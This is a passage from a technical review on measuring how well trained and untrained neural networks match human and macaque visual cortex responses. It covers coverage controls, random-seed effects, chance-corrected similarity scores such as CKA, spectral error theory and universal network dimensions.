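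Leutenegger also tested a simple alternative to a network, using only the brightness and local contrast in each grid cell. With the 4 × 4 grid, these 32 numbers per image predicted V1 responses with a median correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. A good score in V1 therefore doesn't require learned features, so comparisons of networks there should include such a baseline.

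Averaging also affects the comparison with people, because another person's V1 maps the same visual field and so keeps the location information that the networks lose. The brain-referenced scores of 0.80 to 0.93 may therefore understate what the networks could recover with their positions intact. The effect on the profile gap between pretrained and untrained networks is harder to predict. Location might help the pretrained networks more, as it did for accuracy in Leutenegger's data, or it might let untrained networks recover dimensions that depend mostly on where the contrast is.

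Repeating the matched comparison with a grid would answer this. Nakamura and colleagues had not released their code when they posted the study in May 2026, so anyone repeating the comparison would have to rebuild the analysis from the written description. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

The comparison also stops at hV4, although the networks learned to recognise objects and the cortex that represents objects lies further along the visual pathway. Storrs and colleagues found that nine trained networks tied on accuracy in inferior temporal cortex, but nobody has yet used recovery profiles to test whether those networks recover the same dimensions there.

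## Ruling out chance, rank and architecture

Before crediting training with a pretrained network's wider coverage, we have to exclude some duller explanations. The patterns a network predicts might overlap the target reference by chance, for example, or the regression might have allowed pretrained networks more dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues ran controls for these possibilities and several others:

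| Alternative explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of patterns overlaps the reference | Random directions in the response space, or shuffled responses | Lower coverage |
| The reference is just the target's strongest directions | The target's own principal components, equal in number to the reference's rank | Coverage of 0.43, against 0.85 for other brains |
| Pretrained networks have more dimensions to predict with | The same rank for every fit | The gap between pretrained and untrained networks shrinks by a third |
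| The untrained networks had unlucky weights | Four sets of random weights | An average gap of 0.177 in profile mean |
| The result depends on the test images | A reference built from other photographs | Profile means 1% higher on average |
| The result depends on the dataset | 284 synthetic images | A similar separation, except for one untrained network |
| The two halves of the repeats come from different sessions | Halves balanced by session and scanning run | A gap of 0.2143 instead of 0.2140 |

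### Chance overlap and strong directions

Three random directions in a response space of 600 axes cover any given dimension by 3/600, or 0.005, on average. The untrained networks have profile means of about 0.57, so chance overlap explains almost none of their coverage.

Random directions are an easy standard to beat, though, because a regression can predict only mixtures of the target's training responses. Its patterns therefore lean towards directions in which the target varies a lot, even if the source contains nothing useful. Shuffling the responses is a stricter test, because the patterns still come from the target's data, but each image's features are paired with the response to another image, which leaves the regression nothing real to learn. Nakamura and colleagues report that coverage falls under this control too.

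They also tested directly whether strong directions are enough, by replacing a source's predicted subspace with the target's leading principal components. For this test they measured full coverage, which is the weighted average over the whole reference instead of only its first ten dimensions.

One principal component covered 0.18 of the reference and two covered 0.37, about 60% of the most that two dimensions can cover in a typical reference (0.60). Using as many components as the reference's own rank raised coverage to only 0.43. Other people's brains covered 0.85, so they capture much of the reference that the strongest components miss.

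The control is less decisive for untrained networks. For human sources, full coverage (0.85) is lower than the profile mean (about 0.90), so an untrained network with a profile mean of 0.57 may have a full coverage not far above 0.43. Such a network could be recovering little beyond the target's strongest directions.

### Giving every source the same rank

Cross-validation tends to give pretrained networks more dimensions to predict with. The effective rank of the part of the network that the regression used averaged 2.01 for pretrained networks and 1.57 for untrained ones. Since a source's total coverage equals its rank, some of the pretrained networks' advantage could come from having more dimensions, whatever those dimensions are. Nakamura and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at fixed ranks. These are the average brain-referenced scores, where 1 means as much coverage as a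 typical person:

| Rank | Pretrained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by cross-validation | 0.833 | 0.594 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.801 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.819 | 0.161 |

Fixing the rank, so that both networks have the same number of dimensions, removes about a third of the difference. The other two thirds must come from which dimensions the networks recover.

The missing third shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact. Cross-validation drops a dimension when it doesn't clearly improve prediction, so a low rank can mean that the network's remaining dimensions add little. Forcing an untrained network up to rank 3 may add patterns that hardly predict anything but still count fully towards coverage. Free rank is better for measuring how much a network can reliably predict, and fixed rank for testing whether its best few dimensions are the right ones.

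The scores also rise towards 1 at fixed rank, even though the median network already used only 2.2 dimensions. This is probably because the limit applied to the human sources as well. They seem to keep about three dimensions without a limit, so a limit of two would lower the human median that the score is divided by. If so, rank explains most of the gap between pretrained networks and people, which is 0.167 with free rank but only 0.042 at rank 2 and 0.020 at rank 3. A pretrained network's best two or three dimensions would then be nearly the same as those recovered using another person's brain, and its main weakness would be that the regression can't reliably extract as many dimensions from it as from a brain.

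A regression limited in rank can still mix every feature, since a single dimension can combine all 960 features of ResNet-18. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) instead limits the number of features used. For each recorded neuron, the researchers select a few of the network's units with lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero, and then predict the neuron's response from those units with ridge regression. They conclude that this restriction helps separate the match due to training from the match due to architecture. We might expect this if a trained network has single units for features that an untrained network can only approximate by combining many random units.

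### The luck of the random weights

An untrained network's weights depend on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Nakamura and colleagues used seed 42 for the 29 tied pairs, and then measured coverage for three more seeds:

| Architecture | Pretrained | Untrained, mean of four seeds | Untrained, range | Untrained, seed 42 | Gap using the four-seed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
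| ResNet-18 | 0.727 | 0.623 | 0.551 to 0.672 | 0.551 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.776 | 0.582 | 0.496 to 0.636 | 0.582 | 0.194 |
| VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.498 to 0.626 | 0.498 | 0.152 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.770 | 0.513 | 0.507 to 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.258 |

The gap in profile mean averages 0.177 over the four architectures, compared with 0.214 for seed 42 alone. Every pretrained network scores above every untrained copy of itself, so chance can't explain the direction of the result.

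The choice of seed does affect the size of the gap. Of the four seeds, seed 42 gave the lowest score for both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, about 0.07 below their averages. The tied pairs had an average gap of 0.149, and most of them probably involve VGG-16. With an average seed instead, a typical tied pair involving VGG-16 would have a gap of about 0.08, still more than twice the human threshold of 0.035. With the best seed, though, the gap would fall to about 0.02, within the range of ordinary human variation.

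This adjustment is crude, because new weights change the network's accuracy as well as its coverage, and therefore which pairs tie. Nakamura and colleagues give no accuracies for the other seeds. Until someone repeats the matching with all the seeds, the tied result is good evidence that networks with equal accuracy can differ in coverage, but the 0.149 figure is probably too high. The rank comparison seems to have the same problem, since its untrained score of 0.594 agrees closely with the seed-42 results and not with the four-seed average.

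Averaging over architectures also hides some of the variation between seeds. The profile mean varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 for each of the three convolutional networks, but the four-architecture average varies by only 0.027, because high and low values partly cancel. For ResNet-18 alone, the standard deviation is more than half the gap, and its four seeds give a rough 95% interval for the gap of 0.01 to 0.20. The published interval for the overall gap, 0.162 to 0.192, is much narrower because it comes from resampling targets and doesn't include uncertainty about the seeds. Each pretrained network comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much a second run would differ.

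The transformer, ViT-B/16, performs about the same with random weights from different seeds, so its gap of 0.258 is the most reliable of the four.

### Other photographs, synthetic images and shared noise

Each division of the 515 photographs into training and test sets leaves 103 unused. Nakamura and colleagues built a second target reference from the unused photographs and compared every source with it instead. The new profile means were 1.01 times the old ones on average, and the old and new means had a correlation of 0.90. The coverage scores therefore don't depend on one particular set of 103 photographs.

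Changing the kind of image is a harder test. The same eight people had viewed 284 synthetic images, and pretrained networks kept their high brain-referenced scores on these. Untrained networks' scores depended more on architecture, and untrained ViT-B/16 scored unexpectedly high, compared with only 0.570 on photographs. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the images interact strongly with the network's architecture.

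The smaller dataset may also have helped untrained ViT-B/16. Each synthetic reference is based on only 56 or 57 images, so repeated fits may agree on fewer dimensions. Having fewer dimensions would favor this network, which recovered the leading dimension well on photographs but the later ones badly. Comparing the weights of the synthetic and photographic references would test this explanation. Either way, a coverage score depends on both the network and the images, so a ranking from one image set may not hold for another.

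The control for scanning sessions addresses only the risk that random splits could put more showings from some sessions into one half than the other. Nakamura and colleagues rebuilt all 560 references with halves that balanced sessions and scanning runs, and the profile means barely changed (a correlation of 0.996 and an average shift of −0.0015). But balancing doesn't remove noise shared by showings from the same session, such as the effect of drowsiness. A better test would keep all showings from the same session in the same half, though this would exclude photographs whose three showings all fell in one session.

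The noise shared between two people's scans can be large. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, analysed three people's responses to 720 photographs, shown in ten scanning runs. Two of the three saw the photographs in the same order. In the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an object-selective region, the agreement between these two people's dissimilarity tables was 0.062 over all pairs of images, but 0.023 over pairs from different runs. More than half of their apparent agreement came from pairs in the same run, where slow drifts in the signal can make two people's data look alike. Such noise could raise a human reference in any study where people see the shared images in the same order.

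### When unrelated systems look similar

A regression score on new images should be close to zero when the source is unrelated to the target. Many measures without a regression step lack this property. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined this problem for comparisons between artificial networks. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic hypothesis in 2024. It states that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even between vision and language. Much of the evidence is that similarity scores rise with network size.

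One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can be computed from the table of covariances between every unit of one system and every unit of the other. If X and Y hold the two systems' centred activations,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For two unrelated systems, each covariance is near zero but rarely exactly zero, because the number of images is finite. The formula squares the covariances before adding them, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. Gröger and colleagues show that with n images and independent, standardised units, the expected sum is

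dₓ × d_y / (n − 1)

where dₓ and d_y are the numbers of units in the two systems. More units add more errors, and more images make each error smaller.

The effect is large at the sizes common in brain studies. For random normal numbers, CKA comes out at about √[dₓ/(dₓ + n) × d_y/(d_y + n)]. Take one set with 960 columns, the number of features from ResNet-18, and another with 600, about the number of vertices in a typical target:

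| Columns in the first set | Columns in the second set | Images | CKA expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | 600 | 515 | 0.59 |
| 3,840 | 600 | 515 | 0.69 |
| 960 | 600 | 10,000 | 0.07 |

The 3,840 columns correspond to ResNet-50, which would therefore seem more brain-like than ResNet-18 even if both produced random numbers. Real activations are correlated, so they behave like fewer independent columns. Their chance values would be lower than these but would still differ between networks.

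Searching for the best layer inflates scores further. If the scores of 15 unrelated layers vary independently around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will average about 0.035 above that mean. A deeper network has more layers to search, and so more chances of a high score. Höfling and colleagues avoided this by choosing each layer on one set of videos and scoring it on another. Nakamura and colleagues fixed their layers in advance.

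Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and layer search by shuffling. They keep one system's activations in place, shuffle the order of the images in the other, and recompute the score, for example 200 times. The 95th percentile of these chance scores becomes the threshold τ, and for measures with a maximum of 1 the calibrated score is

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative results set to zero. An observed score of 0.65 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.125. If the researchers report the best of many layers, they have to repeat the search after every shuffle and take the best layer each time. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure, and applies each shuffle to all layers at once so that the layers of a network stay aligned with one another.

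With this correction, much of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis disappeared. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a different measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. By chance that share is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the network's width. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

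They expect distance-based measures to depend on width. The usual form of RSA may depend on it less, because it correlates the distances across pairs of images, which removes the average distance. When Leutenegger shuffled the images separately for each of the three people, the agreement between one person's V1 dissimilarity table and the average of the other two was 0.000. An upper noise ceiling, which compares each person with an average that includes that same person, only fell from 0.572 to 0.548, so almost all of it came from comparing people with themselves.

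Held-out regression scores also need checking, because their chance level isn't always zero. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, a model that always predicted the average training response scored −0.092. The analysis pooled the predictions from eight test folds before correlating them with the responses. When a test fold has above-average responses, the training images have a slightly lower average, so the model predicts lower values for folds with higher responses and the correlation becomes negative. Shuffling reveals this bias, and a researcher who assumed chance was zero would underrate a weak but real match. Nakamura and colleagues avoid the problem by correlating predictions and responses within each test set.

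Shuffling requires that the images be interchangeable if the two systems are unrelated. Images from the same run share noise, so a free shuffle breaks up structure that isn't visual and can underestimate chance scores. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data.

### What an untrained network keeps

An untrained convolutional network already does quite elaborate image processing, although random weights are sometimes treated as a zero point. Each filter responds only to a small patch of the image, the same filter operates at every position, and pooling combines neighbouring responses. Stacking layers makes later units depend on larger areas. Even with random weights, a filter responds more to a patch with strong contrast than to a blank one. Early visual cortex shares several of these properties, so we should expect some match before any training.

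The gap between a pretrained network and its untrained copy therefore measures what learning adds to a particular architecture. In the data from Nakamura and colleagues, the average profile mean is 0.57 without training, 0.75 with it and about 0.90 for another person's brain. Subtracting the untrained score as if it were chance would discard a part of the match that may be just as real as the part learning adds. But we can't attribute exactly 0.57 to architecture and 0.18 to learning, because training can replace features that the random network already had. Training also changes how strongly a network's activations vary along each dimension, which affects how well a regression can use that dimension.

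Researchers have used untrained networks as controls for at least a decade. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics of Human Visual Object Recognition* (2016) compared human brain data with five versions of an eight-layer network: one untrained, one trained to recognise objects, one trained to recognise scenes, one trained on real photographs with randomly assigned labels, and one trained to classify structured noise. The untrained network alone cannot separate the effects of training, because random weights remove them all at once. The network with random labels still adjusts its weights to photographs, so comparing it with the object network helps to isolate the effect of meaningful categories.

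Leutenegger cites later studies by Truzzi and Cusack (2020) and Kazemian and colleagues (2025) which found that untrained networks rival or beat trained ones as models of V1. In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for architectures that match the brain with random weights. The resulting networks surpassed pretrained classifiers on both regression and RSA. The architectures that best matched late visual regions became competitive at classifying images once trained.

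These searched networks are strong evidence that architecture matters, but they aren't a baseline without learning. The search used brain data to choose the architecture, so information about the brain entered through the design instead of the weights. A fair comparison would also use brain data to choose the pretrained networks' architectures.

### An untrained advantage that depended on normalisation

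Leutenegger's two studies show how an untrained network can score higher than a trained one for reasons unrelated to vision. In the first, a small convolutional network had an RSA score of 0.053 in V1 when untrained and 0.022 after ordinary backpropagation training. This difference is not clear evidence for architecture, because a single number per image, its brightness, scored 0.054. The trained network had also learned from images 32 pixels wide but was tested on images 224 pixels wide. With 32-pixel test images, the two versions scored 0.045 and 0.046. In LOC, a later region, the trained network scored higher even at 224 pixels, with 0.008 against −0.003.

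The second study traced the V1 advantage to how the analysis treated average responses. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image. If the researcher leaves this constant profile in the data, the correlation between two images' response patterns depends heavily on how strongly each image drives V1 as a whole. That strength depends on the image's contrast. The dissimilarity table then mostly reflects overall response strength. The same happens in a network whose units have different average activations.

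The two networks tracked overall response strength equally well, but the untrained network's table contained less of anything else, so it resembled the brain's table more closely. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the untrained network led by 0.116 when the profile was left in, and it led in all eight people. When response strength was removed from both tables, it fell behind by 0.009. With the dataset's standard normalisation, which removes the profile, none of 28 versions of the analysis favoured the untrained network.

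Leutenegger predicted before running the analysis that leaving the profile in would produce the advantage, which makes the explanation more convincing. But the work covers one small architecture in most detail and doesn't show that the same mistake explains other reports of strong untrained networks. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, also found an advantage for untrained networks with regression, whereas Leutenegger found the trained network ahead with that method.

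"Untrained" networks can also differ in their normalisation settings and the scale of their random weights. Leutenegger tested one version with default normalisation settings and another that first adjusted those settings to a set of images without changing any other weights. In Leutenegger's first study, two of the four learning rules started from weights about 2.4 times as large as the untrained network's, so comparing those rules with the untrained network mixes the effects of learning and starting scale.

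### Separating architecture, training and data

Comparing off-the-shelf networks can't separate these influences, because the networks usually differ in all of them. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, trained versions of one transformer, DINOv3, to vary one factor at a time. Because DINOv3 learns from unlabelled images, they could train it on images that have no everyday categories. They used ridge regression to predict responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset and averaged the correlations over voxels, including many outside visual cortex.

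| What changed | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Training, in the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.03 before, 0.09 after |
| Size, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters | 0.096 to 0.107 |

Training tripled the score, while a fiftyfold increase in model size raised it by about a tenth. Some of the size effect may arise because larger models usually give the regression more features. Size helped most in later regions such as the prefrontal cortex. In V1 and V2, only the smallest models were measurably worse.

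To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter model on 10 million images each. They trained one on photographs of the human environment, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three matched the brain better after training than before. Part of the improvement therefore does not depend on training with images of the human environment, and could come from learning edges and textures that occur in all three kinds of image.

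The copy trained on ordinary photographs scored highest in every region the researchers examined, even V1. Ordinary photographs may teach a network more brain-like features. Alternatively, this copy may have had an advantage because the people in the scanner also saw ordinary photographs, which were unfamiliar to the other two copies. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, and suggest recording brain responses to other kinds of images.

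They also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other vision models, including convolutional networks and models trained with text. The trained versions scored consistently higher, and their scores varied less. This agrees with the coverage results, where trained networks cluster together and untrained ones depend more on architecture.

In the trained DINOv3, early layers best predicted regions near V1 and late layers best predicted regions further away. Before training, this relationship was weakly reversed, and the deepest layers tended to match the earliest brain responses. The untrained network already had a sequence of layers, so it apparently takes learning, not just depth, to make that sequence resemble the one in the cortex. The order appeared gradually, reaching half its final strength after about 4% of training, compared with 2% for the average prediction score.

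### Choosing a baseline

A study needs the baseline that matches its claim:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Is the match better than chance? | The same analysis with shuffled images, including any search for the best layer |
| Does the source recover more than the target's strongest directions? | The target's principal components, equal in number |
| Does learning improve the match? | The same architecture with several sets of random weights |
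| Does it matter what the network learned from? | The same architecture trained on other images or with random labels |
| Is a network necessary? | The brightness and contrast of each part of the image |
| Does the network match the target as well as a person does? | Another person's brain |

Nakamura and colleagues don't include networks trained on other kinds of images or a baseline of brightness and contrast. The baseline would be easy to add, and V1 would be the most informative place to start, because Leutenegger found that brightness and contrast predicted responses there better than any of the networks. If these measurements also covered as much of the target reference as a pretrained network does, the gap of 0.177 would still show that training helps, but the network might have learned little about V1 responses beyond where an image is bright and where its contrast is high.

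## Finding which model dimensions do the predicting

A recovery profile can show that a network recovers the leading dimensions of someone's V1, but not which of the network's own hundreds or thousands of dimensions the regression used. If the regressions for different networks all use the same few dimensions to predict the brain, that could explain why so many networks get nearly the same score.

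### How each dimension adds to the error

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out how much each dimension of a network contributes to the error in predicting a brain region. They built on a general theory of regression that Canatar and others had derived with methods from statistical physics.

The first step is a principal component analysis of the network's activations. Each component, or mode, has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which measures how much the activations vary along it. It also has an eigenvector vᵢ, which gives the position of every image along it. The next step is to find how much of the brain's response follows each mode:

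Wᵢ = ‖Yᵀvᵢ‖² / ‖Y‖²

Y contains every recorded neuron's response to every image. Wᵢ is the share of Y that aligns with mode i, and the shares add up to 1.

A regression learns some modes faster than others. After training on p images, the fraction of Wᵢ that it still gets wrong is

Eᵢ = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

κ acts as an effective penalty. It is larger than the ridge penalty α because a limited number of images can't determine every mode, and researchers find it by solving κ = α + κ Σ λᵢ/(pλᵢ + κ) numerically. The other quantity, γ = Σ pλᵢ²/(pλᵢ + κ)², accounts for random variation in which images end up in the training set. With no training images, Eᵢ is 1 for every mode. As the number of training images p grows, Eᵢ falls towards 0, and it falls fastest for the modes with the largest eigenvalues, so regression learns a network's strongest dimensions first.

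Multiplying Wᵢ by Eᵢ gives the error eᵢ from mode i, and summing over all modes gives the total prediction error. This total can be low with a modest number of images only if most of the brain's response lies along the network's strong modes.

Canatar and colleagues summarise the pattern of errors with two numbers, a radius R and a dimension D:

R = √(Σeᵢ²)

D = (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ²

total error = R√D

D has the same form as the participation ratio but is applied to errors, so it measures how many modes the error is spread across. For a given total error, R is larger when a few modes account for most of it.

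Suppose two networks each have four modes. In network A, pλ is nine times κ for the first three modes and one ninth of κ for the fourth. In network B, pλ equals κ for all four. With many images and so few modes, γ is close to zero, and the errors are:

| Mode | A: share of response | A: fraction missed | A: error | B: share of response | B: fraction missed | B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
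| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.243 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.250 | 1.00 | | 0.250 |

Both networks have a total error of 0.25. Network A has R = 0.243 and D = 1.06, because nearly all its error comes from one mode along which its activations barely vary. Network B has R = 0.125 and D = 4.

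The tie also depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many training images and the same κ, the error would fall to about 0.067 for network A and 0.008 for network B. Canatar and colleagues saw a similar reversal in real data, where one late stage of ResNet-18 had the lowest error of the stages they plotted for inferior temporal cortex (IT) with few training images and the highest with many.

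### The theory against recordings

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory by predicting the recorded responses of macaque neurons from each of 516 processing stages in 32 networks. The V1 and V2 neurons had responded to 135 images of textures, and the V4 and IT neurons to 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds. The researchers kept every activation at every position in the image, trained the regressions on 60% of the images and used almost no ridge penalty. The errors they calculated from the theory closely matched those of the regressions, with an R² of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.90 in V1 and V2.

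Stages with similar total errors often had different combinations of R and D. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust one had about the same errors in V2, V4 and IT, but the robust network's error came from fewer modes. Canatar and colleagues had still expected more variety than they found. All the networks fell within a limited range of combinations, either because the networks are alike or because R and D are mathematically linked.

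R and D also don't show which dimensions of the brain's response a network misses, because Wᵢ adds up the responses of all the neurons. Two networks could have the same error in every mode and still miss different response patterns. The theory can therefore complement a recovery profile but can't replace it.

### What training changes

In V2, V4 and IT, trained networks had clearly lower errors than the same networks with random weights. R fell with training while D rose, so the remaining error was smaller but involved more modes. Training helped only a little in V1, including in a second dataset with 1,250 images. In human V1, Leutenegger's trained network clearly outperformed the untrained one once the analysis kept positions. Canatar and colleagues also kept positions, so pooling can't explain the difference, but the two studies used different species, types of recording and networks.

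Training changes both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of a network's activations. The eigenvalues fall off much faster in an untrained ResNet-50 than in a trained one, so most of the variation is in fewer dimensions. A trained network might therefore predict better because its activations vary along more dimensions, or because those dimensions match the brain's responses better.

The formula can distinguish these explanations because the eigenvalues and the shares Wᵢ enter it separately. Canatar and colleagues calculated the error that ResNet-50 would have in IT with the eigenvalues of one version and the shares of the other. The error was low with the trained network's shares, whichever eigenvalues they used, and the trained network's eigenvalues made little difference. Training helped in IT mainly because it aligned the network's eigenvectors with the brain's responses.

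Nakamura and colleagues reached a similar result using different methods. When pretrained and untrained networks had the same rank, about two thirds of the coverage gap between them remained. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies also used different species and regions. But the swap between trained and untrained versions covers only one architecture and one region.

Eigenvalues matter more in other comparisons. Canatar and colleagues combined eigenvalues from the first stage with shares from the last, and vice versa, in all 32 networks. In V1, the first stage's eigenvalues gave a lower error with either stage's shares. In IT, the lower error came from the last stage's shares.

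The theory assumes that a neuron responds identically each time an image appears. *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Regression* (2024) later applied the same radius and dimension to a different kind of regression and added noise to the source. A given amount of noise harmed predictions most when it lay along the direction that the regression relied on. This would matter for a human source, whose voxels are noisy. Other researchers have since examined a network's dimensions more directly by checking which of them also appear in other networks.

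### Dimensions that recur across networks

Chen and Bonner scored more than 200,000 network dimensions in this way. For each layer, they kept only each feature's strongest response anywhere in the image, then used 72,128 photographs to find the layer's principal components. Each component counts as one dimension.

To score a dimension's universality, they used ridge regression to predict the dimension from another network's activations, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on new images. They repeated this with every other network in the set and used the median correlation as the score. A score near 1 means that almost any of the other networks contains the dimension. To score brain similarity, they predicted the same network dimension from each of eight people's fMRI responses and averaged the correlations. Both scores used 872 photographs from the Natural Scenes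 Dataset.

| Networks in the set | Dimensions | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | The same, controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s trained from different random weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures trained on one task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50s trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

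Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures. A small group in the trained networks scored high on both, and hardly any dimensions were shared with the brain but specific to one network. The last column controls for variance, because universal dimensions tend to be high-variance components, which are usually easier to predict from any source. This control reduces the correlations by roughly 40% to 50%.

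The untrained networks have the highest correlation in the table, but even their most universal dimensions are much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks. Networks can therefore share a dimension that is only weakly present in the brain. Chen and Bonner give the example of networks trained to count the red pixels in an image. The count would be universal among those networks but would have little to do with vision in the brain.

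They next tested how few dimensions a network needs to match the brain. They chose each network's best layer on half of the photographs, rebuilt its activations from only its five or ten most universal dimensions, and ran RSA on the other half. The trained networks' scores didn't fall, and on average rose slightly.

These dimensions capture more than simple image statistics. Chen and Bonner found that the 100 most universal dimensions from the second-to-last layers of the nine ResNet-50s grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports. Similarities between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with similarities based on written captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks.

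The main analysis covered all visually responsive cortex, and the pooling step removed information about position. The results are therefore a better guide to later visual regions than to V1, where much of the response depends on the position of things in the image. The main networks had also all learned from similar photographs, but in a preliminary check with four networks trained on different collections, such as faces or places, some dimensions recurred, and these were again the most similar to the brain.

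### Universal and model-specific halves

Mahner and colleagues looked for recurring dimensions in a different way. For each of their 162 models, they made a table S of how similar the activations were for every pair of object images. They then found a smaller table H, with one row per image and 50 columns, such that

S ≈ HHᵀ

with no negative numbers in H. Each column is a dimension. A principal component has two opposite ends, but a non-negative dimension has only one, so it can be high for pictures of food, for instance, and near zero for everything else. This makes it easier to interpret.

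To measure universality, the researchers paired each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. They averaged how closely the pairs matched and corrected for chance by shuffling the images. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even repeated runs on the same model matched at only about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the practical maximum.

Models with higher average universality were better at predicting IT responses in two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. Other differences between the models could contribute to this strong correlation. For example, 25 of the models had learned narrow tasks, such as removing noise from images, and had low universality. If they also predicted IT poorly, they would raise the correlation.

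Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions at its median universality score and predicted IT from each half separately. The universal half predicted IT significantly better. It was also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (42% correct, compared with 37% for the model-specific half and 33% by chance).

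The universal half doesn't seem to predict better just because its dimensions are larger. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss was almost unrelated to universality (a median correlation of 0.08 within models). In Chen and Bonner's principal components, the universal dimensions tended to have high variance, so this result is better evidence that size alone doesn't explain what universal dimensions have in common with the brain.

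The universal dimensions probably relate to object categories. Crowdsourced raters looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension and found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped images by a shared object or concept. The link between universality and IT prediction remained after the researchers controlled for how strongly each model organised images by category.

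No single design choice explained which models had universal dimensions. Universality had almost no correlation with a model's size (0.08) or its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs (−0.04), and the effect of architecture wasn't statistically significant. The training task had some effect among the narrowly trained models, where object and scene classification gave the most universal dimensions. Further training to match human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models, and prediction of IT also improved. This is closer to an experiment than the correlation across models, but the extra training may have improved prediction in ways unrelated to universality.

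### Why a few dimensions can look like enough

A network reduced to five dimensions can match the brain as well as the full network does in RSA, but Shen, Conwell and Bonner (2024), in *High-dimensional alignment of neural networks and visual cortex*, found that networks and the brain share thousands of dimensions. They applied cross-decomposition, which Gauthaman and colleagues used to compare people, to a trained ResNet-50 and the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They used all the photographs each person had seen, and correlated the matched directions on held-out images.

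The number of shared dimensions was highest in V1 to V4 and lower in the later ventral regions. The network's layers matched the brain to a fairly similar degree along the leading dimensions, but along lower-ranked dimensions only the best-matching layer for a region still correlated reliably with it. A score that depends mostly on the leading dimensions would miss much of this difference between layers.

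Chen and Bonner's result is compatible with this because RSA gives more weight to dimensions with more variance. The distance between two images adds up their differences along every dimension, so dimensions along which images hardly differ have little effect on it. If a network's variances followed the same power law as the brain data of Gauthaman and colleagues, the first ten dimensions would hold about 82% of the variance. CKA squares the variances, so these ten would carry 99.8% of the weight. CKA between the intact network and a version reduced to its first ten dimensions would be 0.999, and it would still be 0.99 if only the first three were kept.

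Cloos and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, showed the problem by gradually adjusting synthetic data to raise its similarity to a reference dataset. When the reference's second component had much less variance than the first, CKA and linear regression scores were already high before the synthetic data captured the second component. Angular Procrustes similarity, which is based on finding the best rotation between the two datasets, captured it earlier. When the components had equal variance, all the measures captured both.

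A dimension must have fairly high variance in both the network and the brain to affect prediction accuracy much. A regression fitted to a few hundred images may not pick up the network's low-variance dimensions, and missing a low-variance dimension of the brain's response barely lowers the score.

Some methods, such as canonical correlation analysis, ignore variance and search for any pair of directions that correlate. Gauthaman and colleagues warn that these matches can arise by chance, so researchers need to check every match on new data. Cross-decomposition includes this check, but it can't identify faint dimensions individually.

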